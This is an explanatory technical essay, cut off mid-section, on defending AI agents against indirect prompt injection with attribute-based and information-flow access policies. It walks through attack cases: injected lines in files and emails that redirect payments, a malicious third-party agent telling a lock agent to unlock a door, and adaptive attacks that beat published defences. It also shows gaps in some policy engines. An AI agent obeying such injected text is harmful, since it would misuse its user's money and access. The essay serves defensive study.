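# Attribute-based access policies as a defence against prompt injection in AI agents

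## Prompt injection and attribute-based access control

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. With a simple chatbot, the harm is usually limited to a bad answer. The harm can be greater with an AI agent, which runs a language model in a loop that proposes tool calls, reads their results and chooses the next step. Those tools may send mail, pay bills or delete files.

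Developers have put much of their effort into training models to ignore such instructions. Another defence leaves the model unchanged and restricts what its tool calls can do. It uses attribute-based access control (ABAC), which organisations already apply to their staff and software. ABAC decides each request by rules about the properties of the requester, the action, the object and the circumstances. For agents, the rules must also cover the source of the text that prompted the request, which ordinary access systems do not record.

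### One turn of the agent loop

Suppose Alice asks an agent to go through her unread mail and pay the electricity bill. The program around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and Alice's request into one text. The model takes this text as input and outputs a tool call, which names a function and its arguments, in this case to read the unread messages in the inbox. The model cannot reach the mail server itself, so ordinary code parses the call, fetches the messages with Alice's credentials and appends them to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text and outputs its next call, perhaps a payment to the electricity company. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer instead of a call.

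In symbols, with *s* for the developer's instructions, *u* for the user's request, *a* for calls and *r* for results, the model *M* computes

*a*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*s*, *u*, *a*₁, *r*₁, …, *a*ₜ, *r*ₜ).

The next call takes every earlier result as input, along with Alice's request. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the developer and the user priority, but that priority is a learned tendency inside *M*, and nothing in the loop enforces it. SQL injection is a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Database programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never parses the data as a command. Nobody has found an equally clean separation for language models, which must read an email as language for the agent to use it, including any requests the email contains.

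So if one of the unread messages comes from a stranger and tells the model to transfer money to the stranger's account, the model may make that transfer its next call. This can happen even though Alice typed nothing wrong and the code that executes the call works as intended.

Greshake and colleagues named this *indirect* prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). In a *direct* injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the developer's rules. Direct attacks have become much easier to resist than indirect ones. According to OpenAI's own figures for its model GPT-5.6 Sol, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% of attacks hidden in emails, web pages, files, code repositories or tool responses. This is probably because the model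 can treat a user's attempt to overrule the developer as suspicious in itself, whereas an indirect attack usually arrives in content the user wanted the model to read.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew about this problem long before language models. Norm Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with a story about a compiler at the time-sharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing records. A user told the compiler to write its debugging output to a file and gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

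A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The stranger in the example has no access to Alice's bank account, but the agent does, so the stranger only needs to get some text in front of the agent. Agents are more vulnerable than Hardy's compiler, which took its dangerous input through a single known argument, the output file name. For an agent, any sentence in any document it opens can serve as the request.

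### What an access policy normally checks

The standard description of ABAC is *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines ABAC as a method that decides whether to authorise a request by checking attributes of the subject, the object and the requested operation, and sometimes conditions in the environment, against a policy. The subject is whoever or whatever makes the request, and the object is what the request would act on. For example, a hospital's policy might allow a read request only if the subject is a nurse, the object is a patient record, the patient is on the nurse's own ward and the nurse is on shift.

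In attribute-based access control, a *policy enforcement point* intercepts every request and holds it while a *policy decision point* looks up the attributes, evaluates the rules and returns permit or deny. The enforcement point then carries out the decision. An agent already has a natural place for the enforcement point, because the model can only propose a call and other code has to execute it. The *policy engine* is the program that checks each proposed call there and allows it, denies it or refers it to a person.

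Role-based access control is older and more familiar than ABAC. An administrator defines roles such as "nurse" or "accounts clerk", attaches permissions to each and assigns people to them. This is simple to audit, but a role does not account for the particular record or the time of day, and organisations that try to express such conditions end up with a separate role for every ward and every shift. ABAC can reproduce a role-based scheme by treating the role as one attribute among several, but it is more work to administer because somebody has to keep the attributes accurate.

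Neither arrangement stops the stranger's payment. The agent acts with Alice's rights, as it must in order to be useful to her, so the attributes that a conventional policy examines come out the same for both payments:

| Attribute | Payment Alice wants | Payment the stranger wants |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Alice's agent, logged in as Alice | The same |
| Operation | Make a payment | The same |
| Object | Alice's current account | The same |
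| Environment | Her laptop, mid-morning, valid session | The same |
| Origin of the text behind the call | Alice and her electricity company | A stranger |

Rules on the details of the call can narrow the gap. A bank can cap the amount or restrict payments to payees Alice has used before. These rules are useful, but an attacker can often choose an action within the limits, and a list of known payees also blocks the first payment to a new plumber. Only the last row distinguishes the two payments by what is wrong with one of them, and a conventional system has no entry for it.

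### Biba's model

The idea of controlling actions by the trustworthiness of what led to them goes back to Kenneth Biba's MITRE Corporation report *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Military work on computer security had concentrated on secrecy, which meant keeping information from flowing down to people without clearance. Biba addressed integrity, where the danger is bad information flowing up into things that people rely on.

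His model gives every subject and every object an integrity level. Under the strict version a subject may not read anything below its own level and may not write to anything above it. An agent could hardly work under that rule, because reading a stranger's email is often the job. Biba also described a more permissive version, the low-water-mark policy, in which a subject may read whatever it likes but sinks to the level of the worst thing it has read. If *i*(*x*) is the integrity level of *x*, then after subject *S* reads object *O*,

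*i*(*S*) becomes min(*i*(*S*), *i*(*O*)),

and *S* may afterwards write to an object *P* only if *i*(*P*) ≤ *i*(*S*).

With two levels, trusted and untrusted, this translates almost directly. Alice's agent starts out trusted and becomes untrusted when it opens the stranger's email. It can then no longer make a payment, because payments require the trusted level. The policy engine only has to check whether the agent has read the email, not whether the email contains an attack or whether the model followed it. Recent systems express this as a condition that a permission can be used only when nothing untrusted has influenced the call.

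The translation also has an old problem of Biba's low-water-mark policy, which is that levels only go down. An agent that reads an ordinary inbox therefore soon loses the right to do anything important, including making the payment Alice asked for.

### How researchers measure injection

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024), is one of two benchmarks from 2024 that recur throughout the literature on defences. It puts the agent in a simulated working environment with 97 realistic user tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes its four domains: an office workspace (email, calendar and cloud storage), a bank, a travel booking service and the messaging program Slack. Each test pairs a legitimate task, such as summarising unread mail and forwarding the summary to a colleague,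 with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The attacker's text appears where untrusted data would naturally turn up, in the body of an email or the contents of a file. The number of pairs depends on the version, and the 2026 paper counts over 900.

After each run, check functions, rather than a language model, score the result by inspecting the state of the environment, for instance whether money moved or an email was sent. The checks also use the record of tool calls, according to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which tested 13 models from six providers in all four domains. Researchers report the *attack success rate*, the share of injection attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and *benign utility*, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. They need both because an agent could achieve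 an attack success rate of zero by refusing every tool call. Many also report *utility under attack*, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes when an injection is present.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan et al., 2024) combines 17 user cases with 62 attacker cases to produce 1,054 tests. In each test, the agent receives a prepared tool response containing a hidden instruction, and the test records whether the agent then calls the tool the attacker specified. Some attacker cases cause direct harm, such as an unauthorised transaction, while others collect private data and send it to the attacker. GPT-4, in a standard agent set-up, followed the injected instruction in 24% of the basic tests, and in nearly twice as many when the injected text included wording to reinforce the instruction. Because the tool responses are written in advance, InjecAgent provides little evidence about whether a defended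 agent can still complete long tasks.

Both benchmarks include a fixed set of attacks, and *AgentDojo* describes its initial ones as relatively simple.

### Hardening the model

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against attackers who knew about them (*The Attacker Moves Second*). Some of the defences were designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden help). The original papers had reported near-zero attack success for most of them. The group attacked each defence by repeatedly proposing candidate texts, scoring how close each came to succeeding, selecting the best and updating the search. Different versions of the attack used a gradient method, reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm to drive the search. The group also ran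 a competition in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand. Attack success exceeded 90% for most of the twelve defences.

Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on the AgentDojo benchmark. Spotlighting uses special markers to help the model distinguish trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content to remind the model of it. The benchmark's stock attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but the researchers' adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Human participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

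The test deliberately assumes an attacker with ample computing power, because the aim was to find out whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to beat. Someone who emails a prompt injection to a stranger's agent gets far less feedback than the search algorithms did, although they can often practise on a copy of the same product. The twelve defences were prompts, retrained models, filters and detectors. None was a rule about which data may influence which tool call, so the results are evidence against the kinds of defence tested but don't show whether such rules work.

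Models have since become more resistant to prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of attacks resisted in its internal indirect-injection tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. On a set of 1,810 attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also released in September, describes results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection evaluation it reports, but says the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. For Opus 5, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces Gray Swan results showing attack success rates of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15.

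Opus 5's 2.0% is not directly comparable with Astra's 8.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol is at 20.0% within 15 attempts in the comparison Schneier quotes but at 27.0% in OpenAI's card, so the two tests evidently differ. If attempts against Opus 5 were independent, each with success probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, or about 3.0% for *p* = 0.2% and *k* = 15. The measured 2.0% is lower, which suggests that the failures cluster, with most scenarios holding on every attempt and a few failing repeatedly. An attacker who finds one of those few would have a much better than 0.2% chance on each attempt.

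Protections around the model account for part of the progress. In Anthropic's adaptive browser test of the older Opus 4.5, with 100 attempts per environment, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% against the model with improved safeguards. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, though zero failures in 129 trials is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. Cheaper models, which developers may well choose for routine agent work, can also be less resistant. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating a computer through its graphical interface.

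The risk that remains at these success rates depends on what an agent is allowed to do and how many people use it. If a planted web page worked at Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2% and 100,000 agents read it, about 200 would obey. That may be tolerable if the agents draft replies, but not if they pay invoices. When Anthropic published the Opus 4.5 results, it wrote that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk". Gray Swan's set is also a fixed collection, gathered before Astra's release, and Nasr and colleagues found fixed collections misleading.

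The main reason to look for a defence outside the model is that training only lowers the probability that the model will follow a given injected instruction, and nobody can list all the texts an attacker might try. A policy engine can base its decisions on a record of what the agent has read, and the wording of an email can't change where the email came from. An attacker can still exploit a wrong label or a badly written rule.

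## How a policy with a trusted-only condition decides on a tool call

To refuse tool calls that untrusted text may have influenced, a policy engine needs a record of that influence. The program around the model keeps this record by labelling each input as trusted or untrusted according to its origin and passing the label on to whatever the agent derives from that input. It then checks the label before executing a privileged action. Security researchers call this information-flow control and had already applied it to ordinary software. TaintDroid, for instance, tracked private data through Android apps. Passing labels on is much harder in an agent because the data also goes through a language model.

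*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) adapts the method to agents in a system called FIDES.

### Labels and how they spread

In FIDES, the developer's instructions and the user's request normally start out trusted. Tools label the results they return. For example, a search of a company's own database might return data labelled trusted, while a public web search might return data labelled untrusted. One label can cover a whole result, or each field can have its own, so a mail tool could mark an email's arrival time as trusted and its body as untrusted.

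In ordinary code, software can track which values go into a calculation and give the result the least trusted of their labels. With a language model, nobody can reliably tell which sentences of the input were used to produce an output. Costa and colleagues therefore give each output the least trusted label of anything in the input, even if most of the input was irrelevant. They mention a more permissive method from Siddiqui and colleagues, which identifies the messages that influenced a response and generates the response again from those messages alone. If none of those messages is untrusted, the new response can be labelled trusted.

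Data must also keep its label in storage. If the agent saves a note after reading a stranger's email, the note is still untrusted when the agent opens it a week later. Otherwise an attacker could get the agent to copy instructions into one of Alice's files and later read them back as trusted text.

### The check in symbols

Write T for trusted and U for untrusted. Costa and colleagues put T below U, written T ⊑ U. The *join* of two labels, written ⊔, is the lowest label at or above both, which with only two levels is simply the higher one. So T ⊔ T = T, and any join that includes U equals U. Biba's model has the order the other way up, with trusted at the top and a minimum in place of the join, but the idea is the same. If a context consists of the messages *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, its label is

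ℓ(context) = ℓ(*m*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*m*ₙ).

A policy sets the highest acceptable label for each tool and for each of the tool's arguments. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the check as follows. A call to tool *f* with label ℓ, and with arguments whose labels are ℓ₁ to ℓₖ, passes only if

ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument *i*,

where π_f and πᵢ are the levels set by the policy. For a payment they are all T. For a tool that only reads, they can be U, which every label satisfies.

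In the simplest kind of agent, the model reads its whole context each time it runs, so the call and all its arguments take the label of that context. The conditions then reduce to the whole-context rule, under which a payment passes only if ℓ(context) = T. The full version of FIDES can label arguments separately, which allows more calls through.

Integrity labels need at least two levels, such as trusted and untrusted. Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list everyone who could have written the data. Joining two labels merges their lists. With these labels, a policy could accept a payment that only Alice and her electricity company had influenced.

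Confidentiality labels work in a similar way but list the people who may read the data, and a join keeps only the people on both lists. If one document is open to Ann, Bob and Carol and another to Bob, Carol and Dan, a summary of the two is open to Bob and Carol. A confidentiality rule allows a message to be sent only if all its recipients are on the list. This limits what an attacker can learn from the action, although an injected instruction can still determine which action the agent takes.

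For tools that send data out, Kolluri and colleagues combine the two kinds of rule, so a call passes if the context is trusted or if every recipient is already allowed to read the data. When the context is trusted, Alice can tell her agent to send a private document to a new accountant. An agent that has just read a stranger's email can still send the document to people who already have access to it, but not to the stranger.

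### Paying a bill from a file

Suppose Alice asks her agent to pay an electricity bill saved in a file. Somebody has added a line to the file telling the agent to pay a different account. The file came from outside, so the tool that reads it labels its contents untrusted.

| Step | What happens | Label of the new item | Label of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program loads the developer's instructions | Trusted | Trusted |
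| 2 | Alice asks the agent to pay the bill in the file | Trusted | Trusted |
| 3 | The model proposes to read the file, and the engine allows it because reading has no trusted-only condition | Trusted | Trusted |
| 4 | The tool returns the text of the file, including the added line | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 5 | The model proposes a payment | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 6 | The engine compares the call's label with the required level, trusted, and blocks the call | – | Untrusted |

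The engine blocks the call whether or not the model followed the added line in step 5, because it compares labels and both possible calls have the same one. This prevents a theft if the model followed the line, but it blocks the payment Alice asked for if the model ignored the line and proposed to pay the electricity company. The engine would also have blocked Alice's payment if nobody had tampered with the file.

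The outcome also depends on the order in which the agent acts. If Alice types a friend's account number and asks the agent to pay him and then read her mail, the engine allows the payment. It blocks the payment if she asks the agent to read her mail first, even though nothing in her mail affected the payment. Costa et al. describe a user who asks an agent to send the top three emails in the inbox to a colleague on Slack. The user chose the tool, the number of emails and the recipient, and only the text of the message comes from the emails. The whole-context rule still blocks the message because the model had read the emails before it proposed the call.

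Some harm remains possible even when the engine enforces the rule perfectly. Costa and colleagues treat the agent's answer to the user as harmless, so an injected instruction can still make the agent tell Alice that her electricity company has a new account number, and she may then make the payment herself. Their framework can also check answers, but an agent that could not report on anything untrusted would be of little use for reading mail. A trusted label also does not guarantee that a call is correct, because the model can misread Alice's request and pay the wrong person even without an attack.

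### Denying the call, asking the user or withdrawing the tool

The simplest response to a failed check is to abort the whole run, as in the loop that Costa and colleagues describe. Alice then gets nothing, not even the parts of her request that needed no privileged action. The system can instead refuse only the one call and tell the model, so that it can finish the rest or explain the problem. But when Kolluri and colleagues let their test agents continue after failed checks, the agents in most of the unsuccessful runs kept proposing calls that violated the policy and made no progress.

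Asking Alice works well for the bill because she sees the payee and the amount, and she probably knows who supplies her electricity. Some products already ask often. Kolluri and colleagues cite GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, which can read without permission but needs the user's approval for other tool calls. An engine with labels has to ask only about calls that fail the check. Asking less often matters because, as Costa and colleagues warn, people tire of confirmation prompts and attackers can talk them into approving things.

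Kolluri and colleagues' agent, PRUDENTIA, further reduces the number of approval requests because it can ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each call. In their example, an email has ten items for a to-do list, each of which needs a privileged action. Without an endorsement, the agent would have to ask for approval ten times after reading the email. If the user endorses the email, its label changes to trusted and the agent can complete all ten actions without asking again.

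Endorsement is riskier than approval, because the user has to judge the data before knowing which actions will follow from it. If Alice skims the file, recognises her electricity bill and endorses it, the added line becomes trusted along with everything else, and the engine will allow the theft. A prompt to approve the payment would have shown her the wrong payee. Endorsement therefore suits short texts that the user will actually read. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer an equivalent for confidentiality that would let a user clear private data for release in general, because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation. They keep approval of each call for releasing private data.

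Once the context becomes untrusted, the program could also leave privileged tools off the list that it sends to the model. The basic agent in Costa and colleagues' paper always sends the full list. With a shorter list, the model would propose fewer calls that are bound to fail, but it would also not propose a specific payment for Alice to approve, and may tell her that it has no way to pay bills. The policy engine would still have to check every call, since a model can output the name of a tool that is not on its list.

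PRUDENTIA keeps the tools available and tells the model the policy by including in each tool's description the rule that governs it. The agent also tracks the label of its own context. Before it reads untrusted data, it has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. The aim is for the model to choose a plan that avoids failed checks, if one exists. Corrupting this planning doesn't let an attacker bypass the policy, because the engine makes the same checks regardless of what the model intends.

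### The attributes in SEAgent

Costa and colleagues write their policies as conditions on labels. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines labels with the other attributes of ABAC in a small rule language. Its system, SEAgent, takes its name and much of its syntax from SELinux, an extension of Linux that enforces centrally defined rules on programs.

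SEAgent is meant to prevent what Ji and colleagues call privilege escalation. For a user's request *q*, let *T*_q be the smallest set of tool calls and messages between agents that would fulfil it. Any action outside *T*_q is privilege escalation. The theft in the bill example fits this definition because *T*_q contains the payment to the electricity company but not the other payment. However, no program can compute *T*_q in advance, and the definition assumes that an all-knowing judge supplies it. SEAgent instead looks for flows of information that tend to lead to actions outside the set.

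It assigns attributes to three kinds of component. One is the database for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a store of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input.

| Component | Attribute | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Object | LOCAL, EXTERNAL, PHYSICAL | Whether it works on the local system, an outside service or a device |
| Tool | Action | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE | Whether it retrieves information, changes stored content or does something such as sending a message |
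| Tool | Sensitivity | LOW, MODERATE, HIGH | How much harm the operation could do |
| Tool, database | Privacy | GENERAL, PERSONAL | Whether the data it returns is personal |
| Tool, database, agent | Integrity | TRUSTED, UNFILTERED | Whether the data it returns, or the agent itself, has passed a check |

Ji and colleagues' vocabulary differs slightly from NIST's. They use "subject" for every component with attributes and "object" for the kind of place where a tool operates.

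Of the tools in the InjecAgent benchmark, the one that reads Gmail messages is labelled EXTERNAL, READ, HIGH, PERSONAL and UNFILTERED, and the one that pays bills is labelled EXTERNAL, EXECUTE, HIGH, GENERAL and TRUSTED. The payment tool can be TRUSTED because the attribute describes what a tool returns, which in this case is little more than a confirmation. It does not mean that anyone can use the tool safely.

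These attributes are fixed in advance for each tool. Every message that the Gmail tool returns is UNFILTERED, whether it comes from a stranger or from Alice's sister. FIDES can label individual results and fields, so it can make distinctions that SEAgent cannot. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that fixed attributes make decisions predictable and easy to audit. Someone still has to assign the attributes correctly, and in their tests a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them.

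### The graph of information flows

While the agent works, SEAgent builds a directed graph of how information passes between the user, agents, tools and databases. The graph starts with an arrow from the user to the first agent. Each time an agent calls a tool, SEAgent adds a node for that call, records the call's arguments and draws an arrow from the agent to the node. When the tool returns a result, SEAgent draws an arrow back. It also draws an arrow from a database to an agent that receives passages from it, and from one agent to another when the first sends the second a message.

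In the bill example, the path runs from Alice to the agent, to the file reader, back to the agent and on to the payment tool. The engine examines the graph after the model has proposed the payment but before the tool runs. If it blocks the call, the graph gets no arrow back from the payment tool.

With a single agent, this is equivalent to tracking the whole context. All tool results go to the same agent node and all calls come from it, so the graph has a path from anything the agent has read to any call it proposes next. With several agents, the graph can be more precise, because an agent keeps its privileges if it has received nothing from an untrusted source, either directly or through another agent.

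SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' contexts after each round, which runs from a user's request to the final answer. Otherwise a web search for one request would block a payment for a later one. When a new request needs earlier text, a memory module restores it along with the graph arrows from its original sources.

### Goal, Path and Rule

A SEAgent policy has three lines. The Goal line gives the decision, which can be to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. The Path line describes a pattern of nodes in the graph, and the Rule line sets conditions on their attributes. The policy against poisoned databases reads:

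```
Goal deny
Path db:$A -> * -> tool:$B
Rule A.integrity=="UNFILTERED" AND (B.sensitivity!="LOW")
```

A and B are variables, and the asterisk is a wildcard for anything between them. The policy denies a call to any tool above low sensitivity if information from an unchecked database could have reached it.

Ji and colleagues use four policies in their experiments. All four have the goal "deny" and look for a path from a source A to a tool B.

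| Threat | Source A | Calls to B that the engine denies |
|---|---|---|
| Injected tool results | A tool that is EXTERNAL and UNFILTERED | WRITE or EXECUTE calls of MODERATE or HIGH sensitivity |
| Data theft by email | A tool that is PERSONAL and of HIGH sensitivity | Any call to the email-sending tool |
| Poisoned databases | A database that is UNFILTERED | Any call above LOW sensitivity |
| Untrusted agents | An agent that is UNFILTERED | Any call above LOW sensitivity |

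The policy on untrusted agents addresses a version of the confused deputy problem. Ji and colleagues describe a household system in which one agent controls a smart lock. The user installs a third-party web-search agent whose hidden instructions tell it to ask the other agents to unlock the front door before each search. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the lock agent does and would obey the request. SEAgent labels the search agent UNFILTERED because nobody has verified it, finds the path from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool, and denies the call, even if the lock agent is trustworthy.

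The policies on databases and untrusted agents are stricter than the one on tool results because they make no exception for read-only tools. Many of these tools, including the Gmail reader, have HIGH sensitivity. An agent therefore can't open the user's mail in the same round after retrieving a passage from an unchecked database, though it can after reading an unchecked web page.

The policy against injected tool results applies only to EXTERNAL sources, so it can miss an injection in a local file. Ji and colleagues' criteria give file input and output as the example of LOCAL. If a tool that reads Alice's bill from her disk gets that label, the policy doesn't apply to it, however untrusted the file's contents. The other three policies don't apply either, since the task involves no email, retrieval database or untrusted agent, so the engine allows the payment to the thief. If the same bill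 is in Dropbox, whose tools are EXTERNAL in the InjecAgent labels, the engine denies both payments.

The Object attribute records where a tool operates, not where the data came from. People often save attachments and downloads to disk, so a tool that reads local files can return data from outside. In API-Bank, another benchmark Ji and colleagues use, the tools that look up meetings and reminders are also both LOCAL and UNFILTERED. A deployer could close this gap by removing the EXTERNAL condition, but the engine would then also block every task that reads an unchecked local source before taking a significant action.

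The email policy has no condition on trust, so it stops an agent from reading Alice's calendar and emailing her appointments to her husband, even if she made every entry herself and asked the agent to do this. A typical task in AgentDojo is to summarise unread mail and forward the summary to a colleague. This violates both the email policy and the one on injected tool results, because Ji and colleagues label the tool that gets unread mail EXTERNAL, HIGH, PERSONAL and UNFILTERED, and the one that sends email EXECUTE and MODERATE. Kolluri and colleagues' rule for outgoing data would allow the summary if the colleague already had permission to read the mail.

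The published text also contains some errors that anyone reimplementing SEAgent would need to correct. The policy on injected tool results tests an attribute called "integrality", but the grammar of the rule language has only "integrity". A more serious problem is that the published algorithm compares a pattern only with paths of the same length, so the asterisk would stand for exactly one node. The path from the search agent through the lock agent to the lock has three nodes and matches. A path from a tool that reads text messages, through two agents, to a tool that uninstalls apps has four nodes and would not match. The two-node path from an untrusted agent to a tool that it calls directly would not match either. Ji and colleagues say that the asterisk covers indirect paths, so their software probably lets it stand for any number of nodes.

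### Which policy applies, and what happens if none does

More than one policy can match the same call. SEAgent sorts policies by specificity, putting those with fewer wildcards and more precisely defined nodes first, and applies the first one whose Path and Rule both match. This lets a deployer make exceptions. For example, the Rule line can test a tool's arguments against a text pattern, so a policy could allow payments to the electricity company's account number even after the agent has read an untrusted file. If that policy's Path had no wildcard, SEAgent would check it before the general policy that denies such payments.

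If no policy matches, SEAgent allows the call. Policy writers must therefore anticipate every dangerous flow, and any they miss stays open, as with the local file. If SEAgent denied unmatched calls instead, an omission would block legitimate work, but users would notice and report it. Ji and colleagues present their four policies as a base for deployers to extend and do not claim that they are complete.

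A policy with the goal "ask" shows the user the path of information and a short description of the risk. The user can refuse the call (the default), allow it for the current round, or choose "always allow this pattern". If the user chooses the last option, SEAgent writes a new policy that allows that exact path and gives it priority from then on.

This is convenient for someone who pays a bill from a file every month, but it could be dangerous. Suppose a deployer changes the policy on injected tool results from "deny" to "ask", and Alice chooses "always allow" for a genuine bill. As Ji and colleagues describe it, the new policy consists of the goal "allow" and the path from the file reader through the agent to the payment tool, and they mention no condition on the payee. Without one, the engine would also allow a payment next month to an account that a stranger had added to the file, without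 asking Alice. It would be safer to copy the approved account number into the Rule line.

### Rules without origin labels

Other systems check tool calls with explicit rules but do not label data by origin. Progent, by Shi and colleagues, restricts which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. According to a short account in *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), Progent generates a policy for each task and may tighten it as the task proceeds. It checks the policy with a solver for logical formulas, and adding a permission requires the user's approval.

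If Alice gives the electricity company's account number in her request, this kind of rule can limit payments to that number. Unlike the whole-context rule, it then allows the right payment and blocks the theft even after the agent has read an untrusted file. But in the bill example Alice names only the file, and the account number is inside it. A policy written before the agent opens the file must either allow any payee, including the thief, or rely on a list of payees from somewhere else. The alternative is to ask Alice to approve the account once the agent has found it.

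*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a central service for organisations that run many agents. A small client, which takes about ten lines of code to add, intercepts each tool call and sends the details to a server. The server applies its rules and can also consult a language model or a person. It then allows the call, denies it or sends it for review. Rules can refer to the agent's identity, the tool's attributes, the arguments, the target address and the history of the session.

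Each agent in AgentGuard has a trust level, which the client supplies as a fact about the agent, like its role. The trust level is not an origin label, and it does not fall when the agent reads a stranger's email. An administrator could probably get a similar effect from the session history, with a rule that denies payments after any call to a tool that reads outside content. That would be another form of the whole-context rule, and it would also block Alice's payment. Luo and colleagues give no sample rule and report no tests, so it is hard to judge how well the system would handle such cases.

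MetaPermit, a system by Ma and colleagues, comes closest to checking whether the user wanted a call. For each proposed call, a language model fills in five attributes, each from a fixed set of values. Ordinary code then checks those values against an ordered list of rules and applies the first that matches. If none matches, or if the model's output is invalid, MetaPermit denies the call.

In Ma and colleagues' example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob an overpayment of $1,500. The agent looks through her transactions and finds a note from an attacker, Eve, that impersonates Alice and asks for the money to go to Eve. If the agent proposes that payment, the model should describe it like this:

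| Attribute | Possible values | Payment to Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | True, false | True |
| Is the user's goal clear? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible | Clear |
| How risky is the action? | High, low | High |
| Does the tool serve the user's goal? | Direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned | Direct |
| Does the request justify the arguments? | Aligned, misaligned | Misaligned |

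One of the rules denies any call whose arguments the user's request does not justify. The engine blocks the payment and returns the reason to the agent as a tool result. The agent can then propose to pay Bob, and the engine allows that call. The whole-context rule would have blocked both payments once the agent had read the note.

MetaPermit gives up certainty to achieve this. The same five values always lead to the same decision, and an auditor can inspect both the values and the rule. But a language model supplies the values, and its input includes the results of earlier tool calls, including Eve's note. Only the first two attributes in the table depend on Alice's request alone, so retrieved text cannot affect them. Ma and colleagues argue that producing a whole combination of values that satisfies a rule is harder for an attacker than persuading a model to answer "allow". In their example,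 however, the first four values should be the same for Bob and Eve, so an attacker would only need to change the fifth from misaligned to aligned to get the money.

The bill in the file is a harder test than the refund. Alice named Bob in her refund request, so the model can compare the payee with what she typed. When she asks the agent to pay the bill, she names nobody, so the model has to use the text of the file to work out which payee her request justifies, and the attacker wrote part of that text.

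## Rules on where each argument of a tool call came from

Alice's payment fails under the whole-context rule because the agent read an untrusted file before proposing it. The rule gives the whole call one label, even though its parts can come from different sources. Alice decided to make the payment, but she didn't type the amount, so it has to come from the bill. If she has paid the electricity company before, the account number can come from her list of saved payees, which strangers can't edit.

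A finer rule checks separately who decided to call the tool and who supplied each argument. The condition in the previous section already allows this, because a call passes if ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument *i*, and the levels π_f and πᵢ can differ. A policy could require T for the decision to pay and for the payee, but accept U for the amount. The table compares three policies for a case in which Alice alone made the decision to pay.

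| Arguments that must be trusted | Payee from Alice's saved list, amount from the bill | Payee and amount from the altered bill |
|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed | Allowed |
| Payee | Allowed | Blocked |
| Payee and amount | Blocked | Blocked |

Only the middle policy lets the agent pay the bill and also stops the theft. Somebody who alters the file can still change the amount, but the money goes to the electricity company, which can refund it.

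The engine needs a separate label for each argument to apply such a policy. An ordinary agent can't provide these labels because everything it writes takes the label of its whole context. Researchers have addressed this in two ways. Some keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the calls, so its output is still trusted. Others let the model read everything and then check whether each sensitive argument appears in text from a trusted source.

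### The dual-model pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the agent's work between two language models. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and can call tools. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary code, which he calls the controller, runs the tools, stores untrusted results under variable names, and shows the privileged model only the names.

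Alice's bill would go through the system like this:

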